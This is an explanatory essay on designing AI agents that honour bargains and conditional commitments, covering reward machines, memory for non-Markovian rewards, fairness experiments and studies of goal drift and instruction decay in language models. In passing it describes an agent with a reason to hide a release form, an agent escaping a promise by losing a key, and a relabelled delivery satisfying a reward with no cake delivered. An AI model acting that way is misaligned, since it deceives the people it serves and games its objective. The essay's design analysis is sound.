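Alice can protect herself by deciding in advance to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If she accepts Bob's demand with a probability of one half, he expects 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.495, slightly less than from a fair coin, so he has no reason to make the demand. If he makes it anyway, she expects 0.305, only 0.005 less than if she always gave in. She can accept smaller demands more often. If Bob honestly thinks a 55 per cent chance is fair, she can accept almost four times in five and still leave him no better off than with a fair coin.

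This works only if Bob learns of Alice's policy before he commits. Otherwise, they fight half the time. Bob's tactic also requires that he can prove his commitment without Alice's help and that she cannot deny receiving the proof. If he can prove his program only by constructing it jointly with her, she can decline to take part until he drops the demand.

### When earlier offers count

History-dependent preferences can also delay an agreement. In *Bargaining with history-dependent preferences* (Li, 2007), two impatient players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each would rather have no agreement than one that leaves them worse off, after discounting for the delay, than accepting an earlier offer would have.

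This makes generous offers risky. If Alice offers Bob 40 per cent and he turns it down, he will never again accept anything worth less to him than that offer was on the day she made it. Since waiting reduces the value of the pie, the share he requires keeps rising. Alice therefore starts with a small offer, Bob does the same, and both concede gradually. In the standard version of this game, two fully informed players agree at once.

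In *Bargaining with History Dependent Preferences* (Li, 2004), more patient players take longer to agree. Li calculates that as they become infinitely patient, the division approaches Nash's solution, but half the pie's value is lost. Two identical players would each get a quarter of the original value. The pattern can survive if players devalue a worse offer instead of refusing it. *Bargaining with reference dependent preferences* also finds gradual concessions and delay when earlier offers shift the standard by which the parties judge a result, and the loss may persist even when each round of waiting reduces the value very little.

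Builders who want an agent to honour past agreements should therefore be careful about what counts as an agreement. An agent that cares about a signed agreement helps Bob after the toss, but if it also treats everything it was ever offered as owed to it, Alice will be afraid to offer it anything.

### When both parties want out

Binding an agent too tightly to an agreement is a problem when everyone it serves has changed their mind. After Alice develops her nut allergy, she and Bob both want him to have the cake. The agent can accept changes that both approve, as with the move to Boston, provided it loses nothing by doing so. If it scores 1 for delivering the cake to Alice and 0 if they release it from the agreement, it has a reason to hide the release form. The builders can remove that reason by giving a released agreement the same value as a completed one.

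A release clause can weaken the deal, depending on how the deal works. Suppose the agent can do nothing to the cake except burn it, and the agreement tells it to do so if the loser resists. Bob loses and resists. Burning the cake would leave both with nothing, while a second toss would give each an even chance, so Alice agrees to release the agent and toss again. Bob expects this from the start, so the threat of burning doesn't deter him from resisting.

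If the agent holds the cake and simply delivers it to the winner, the clause does no harm. After heads Alice is about to get everything she wanted, and Bob has nothing to offer that would make her sign. In general, the parties can't talk each other out of a result on the Pareto frontier, because any change would hurt one of them. They can talk each other out of a punishment that hurts both. (An agent whose weights rise to keep a party from leaving has a kind of renegotiation built in.)

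Bob might still threaten Alice into signing. The agent can require them to sign separately, in front of a witness, but it can't be sure he didn't threaten her beforehand.

### I cut, you choose

Ngo draws a different lesson from these ways to cheat. Parties who can't trust each other's reports or promises should adopt a procedure that each of them does best by following, rather than build an agent that maximises a weighted sum. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Bob cuts a cake, and Alice chooses a piece. Bob cuts it in half because he expects Alice to take the larger piece. Nobody has to report a utility function, and each ends up with half a cake, which neither would risk in a fight.

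Votes, auctions and markets are other candidates. Ngo suggests that parties bargain over which procedure to use instead of over results, because a procedure also covers decisions they didn't foresee. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes similar mechanisms for language-model agents, such as contracts under which agents pay each other depending on what they do. Roommates might agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning service. These mechanisms don't require agents to care about anyone else's welfare, but someone still has to collect the payment.

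Even when one person cuts and the other chooses, the cutter can exploit what he knows about the chooser's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is lemon. Bob likes both equally, but he knows that the chocolate half makes up 80 per cent of the cake's value to Alice. He cuts one piece with 63 per cent of the chocolate and no lemon. She takes it, because it is worth 50.4 per cent of the cake to her, and he keeps a piece worth 68.5 per cent to him. By her own standards she does no worse than with an even split, but he gets nearly all the gain from their different tastes. If he has misjudged her and she prefers the other piece, he is left with 31.5 per cent.

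Ngo doesn't expect every problem to have such a neat procedure, and this one doesn't work if the cake is indivisible. If Alice and Bob can pay each other, they can use a close substitute in which Bob names a price and Alice decides whether to buy the cake from him or sell it to him at that price. If the cake is worth 1 to each of them in money, he names 0.5. The buyer gets a cake worth 1 for 0.5, the seller gets 0.5 in cash, and neither has a bad result to back out of. Payments can't replace the lottery for the paperclip and staple maximisers, who still need an agent that will honour it.

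## Specifying and training such an objective

Before anyone can inspect an agent's objective, someone has to write it down and get the agent to pursue it. One common way to train the agent is reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to collect as much reward as it can.

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a set of states. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to the next state s′. The environment has the Markov property if the probability of each next state depends only on s and a. A Markovian reward has the form R(s, a, s′), so it doesn't depend on anything that happened before s either.

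A Markovian reward can't express the objective for the cake if the state doesn't include the result of the toss. Suppose somebody has put the coin back in a drawer, so that the room looks the same after heads as after tails. A Markovian reward then gives the same number for handing Alice the cake in both cases. The event-conditional objective requires 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so its reward is non-Markovian.

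### Adding a memory

The standard fix is to add a memory to the state. For the cake, one bit is enough if nobody can deliver the cake before the toss. The bit starts at "tails", switches to "heads" if the coin lands heads, and then stays fixed. The agent can now tell whether it is in a given room after heads or after tails. The reward depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so it is Markovian again. If the agent could deliver the cake early, the memory would need a third value, "not tossed yet", for which delivery earns nothing.

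In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a general tool. The designers list the events that matter, and a labelling function determines which of them happened at each step. A reward machine has a small number of states of its own, moves between them when those events occur, and sets the reward accordingly. In one example, a robot gets no reward for reaching an office until it has picked up coffee. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to a state where reaching the office is rewarded.

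A machine for a promise, with a cost of 0.4 for breaking it, could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | The agent promises Alice the cake | Promise open | 0 |
| Promise open | Alice receives the cake | Kept | 0 |
| Promise open | Alice releases the agent | No promise | 0 |
| Promise open | The deadline passes | Breached | −0.4 |

The agent adds these numbers to whatever else it earns. A passing deadline costs it 0.4 only if it made a promise.

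A reward machine can also speed up training. Suppose the coin lands heads in a practice round and the agent takes the cake to Alice. The training program can work out that the same trip would have earned nothing after tails, and let the agent learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a basic learning method with this addition still arrives at the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

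The machine has finitely many states, so it can only count up to a fixed limit. For example, it can keep track of up to ten cakes that the agent owes Alice by using one state for each number.

### What a memory costs

An agent could avoid choosing what to remember by storing its whole history. Pitis notes that the number of possible histories can grow as fast as (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the length of the history. With ten states, two actions and a length of ten, that is 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. A learner can practise in only a tiny fraction of them. By contrast, the bit for the coin only doubles the number of states, and Pitis's agent for parties with different patience needs one extra number for each objective.

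Experiments on fairness show that even a single number can cause problems if it keeps growing. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80 per cent of the time, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward is the sum of log(nᵢ + 1) over the customers, where nᵢ is the number of doughnuts customer i has had so far. For two customers, three doughnuts each would score 2.77, while six for one and none for the other would score 1.95.

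They tested each kind of memory in ten runs. The fairest agent kept a full tally and, after each step, also learned from up to 32 imagined versions of that step with different tallies. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn for itself what to remember, stopped wasting doughnuts sooner but ended up less fair. In a simulation of 40 lending decisions, a bank had to treat two groups of applicants equally and still make a 10 per cent profit. Every method reached the profit target, but the agent that learned from imagined versions was again the fairest.

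Longer tasks expose the weakness of a full tally. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, trained an agent to share two items at each step among ten people. With a full tally it shared well over 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent with no memory. Kumar and Yeoh put this down to the growing tallies, which give the agent ever more situations to learn about. Agents with a fading tally coped with every length they tried:

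new tally = γ × old tally + latest benefit.

If γ is 0.99 and no benefit exceeds 1, the tally never exceeds 100, and each past benefit's weight halves about every 69 steps.

Letting the weight of past events fade works better for doughnuts than for agreements. If the result of a coin toss lost half its weight every 69 steps, the loser would gain by stalling. Since the record of a toss doesn't grow, the agent can instead keep it at full weight for as long as the agreement lasts.

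### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markovian reward can express some tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markovian reward makes the four policies that each keep to one direction better than every policy that mixes directions.

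In another of their examples, the agent should choose different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. The two theatre tickets had the same structure, so a separate reward for each month couldn't make the merged agent take turns. Memory solves both problems. For instance, if the state includes the agent's first move, the designers can penalise any later move in a different direction.

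Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable Markovian reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Designers who don't know which environment their agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found a limit that matters more for bargains. When an agent has one reward for Alice and another for Bob, a single Markovian reward can reproduce the parties' ranking of all policies only if their rule for combining the two rewards amounts to a weighted sum. This result, which they compare to Harsanyi's theorem, excludes the married couple's product rule and the rule of maximising the lower of the two expected rewards.

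Letting a reward depend on everything that has happened in a history isn't enough to express the product of two expected utilities, because that product also depends on histories that didn't happen. Skalse and Abate suggest training methods that optimize such an objective directly instead of first turning it into a reward.

They also discuss instructions about what an agent must be able to do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designers can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward from that list. But no single reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction makes no real difference. An instruction of this kind, "stay able to deliver the cake", would stop an agent from escaping its promise by losing the key to the cake tin.

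These limits apply when the reward must rank all policies. If the designers care only about the best policy, and that policy always picks the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. But training rarely finds the best policy for a complicated task, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies sensibly.

### One clause, three failures

Suppose Alice and Bob's agreement contains this clause: "If the coin lands heads, the agent shall deliver the cake to Alice by Friday." A reward machine can encode it in a few lines, but somebody still has to define the events.

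| What happens | What an agent that follows the wording does | What both parties meant |
|---|---|---|
| A practice toss lands heads, then the real one lands tails | Takes the cake to Alice | Bob gets the cake |
| Alice is out on Friday and it is raining | Leaves the cake on her doorstep | The agent keeps it dry until she is home |
| A flood closes the road until Saturday | Stops trying, because it has already paid for the breach | The agent delivers it a day late |

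The practice toss shows that the parties have to specify which event counts. They could name a particular toss, at noon on Monday, and a witness to certify the result, but they would then need a deputy in case the witness falls ill. The agent also has to find out what the witness reported. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a store in which each commitment has a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). The agent can detect some triggers only by checking an inbox or a dashboard, so if it doesn't open the witness's email, it won't learn that it owes Alice a cake.

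The cake gets wet because the word "deliver" is vague. The parties could define it as handing the cake to Alice in person, but then the agent would refuse to give the cake to her sister when Alice is in hospital. Or they could leave the word vague and appoint someone to settle doubtful cases. The agent would then try to predict that person's ruling, which is usually closer to what the parties meant than a fixed definition.

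Nobody planned for the flood, and it exposes a flaw in the machine for promises. Once the machine reaches "Breached", nothing the agent does can change its reward for the promise. The designers could subtract 0.4 from the reward at the deadline and a little more for each day after that, so that delivering late is still better for the agent than never delivering. But they can't list every disaster. A general instruction to wait and ask both parties would cover unlisted cases, but whoever gains from delay would then look for one.

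An agent bound by several agreements needs a rule for conflicts between them, such as giving priority to the earlier promise, and dated records to apply that rule. The agent shouldn't erase a promise that has expired. The memory system in *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) marks a settled commitment as no longer valid but keeps the record, so the agent stops acting on the commitment but can still show that it existed.

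The agent's concepts may also change. If its labelling function is a neural network, an update might make it count a courier's receipt as a delivery. The reward machine would be the same, but the agent could now satisfy it without Alice getting any cake. Freezing the old network would prevent this, but would leave the agent unable to recognise new kinds of delivery. As a compromise, the parties could agree on a set of test cases when they sign, and allow only updates that don't change how the network classifies them.

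### When the agent isn't sure

Labelling functions make mistakes even when their definitions are good. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from other minerals. If it wrongly concludes that it has gold, it heads for the depot and fails its task. After one such error, the agent's estimate of the reward machine's state may stay wrong.

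An agent can instead assign a probability to each state of the machine. But a penalty large enough to bind an agent that is certain of the state may then be too small. Suppose Bob's agent has lost the toss and thinks there is a probability p that its promise to comply is still in force. With a penalty of 0.4, fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.4p and complying is worth 0, so the agent fights whenever p is below 75 per cent, even if it is 70 per cent sure it is bound. At 70 per cent, it would give up as much as 0.07 in utility to learn from Alice whether the promise still holds. With a penalty of 4, it fights only if p is below 7.5 per cent, but a penalty that large also gives blackmailers more leverage.

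Agents can still be trained when labels are unreliable. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) developed a method that learns the reward machine itself from noisy records of events. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handmade reward machines, and better than recurrent networks.

### A rule in the instructions

The agents in these experiments operated in small simulated worlds with a short list of events. A language model can handle a much wider range of agreements, and the easiest way to give it a conditional objective is to state it in the model's instructions.

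Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested instructions of this form. A model managed a simulated investment fund and had to pursue one goal, such as profit, until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to another, such as low emissions. The model had to check the fund's size itself. All four models strayed further from the second goal when the first phase was longer. They strayed partly by inaction, keeping stocks they should have sold after the switch.

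Models from later in 2025 did better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that these models consistently recognised when to switch goals, and most then kept close to the second goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were exceptions. The researchers also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had failed to switch properly. After a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. A cake agent with this fault would know that Bob had won but leave the cake at Alice's house.

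*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes remembering a constraint from still acting on it. Models have trouble with both. In *SEQUOR* (2026), their accuracy in following even a single instruction fell as conversations grew longer, and it fell much more steeply when users added several instructions one after another.

*TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether a model applies a rule when its condition comes up later. In some tasks, one early remark gives an if-then rule and another reveals whether the condition holds. According to *Memory That Looks Forward*, a system that searched its stored conversation for relevant passages scored only about 52 per cent. Such searches fail because the later message may have little in common with the rule. For example, the rule might involve a coin, but the message "Bob is asking about dessert" doesn't mention one.

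A rule can also disappear from the text. When a session becomes too long for a model to process, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured how this affected seven models' compliance with company rules they had received at the start of a session. Summarising raised violations of a ban on emailing outsiders by 62 percentage points, and of a ban on emails in languages other than English by 67. It had little effect on compliance with safety norms that the models follow without instructions.

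### A goal from training

That contrast suggests that a model can retain what it learned in training even after it loses its instructions. But the norms that persisted are general, and developers train them in before deployment. An agreement such as "The cake is Alice's if Monday's coin lands heads" concerns a single future event. Retraining a large model for every such agreement would be slow and expensive.

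A more practical design would train the model to keep recorded agreements in general and store each particular agreement outside the model. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a suitable store for safety rules, which adds the applicable rules back to the model's context whenever it resumes a task. Storing agreements this way would protect them from summaries that omit or distort them, but training would still have to make the model act on them.

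The stock-trading experiments don't show whether training can give an agent such an objective, because they tested only how well models follow a written goal. Good behaviour during training doesn't prove that an agent has learned the intended goal either. Suppose its trainers reward it for giving the cake to whoever won the toss, and the winners always smile. An agent that has learned to serve the person who smiles earns the same reward as one that has learned to honour the toss. The trainers can tell the two apart by having a loser smile, but only if they think to run that test.
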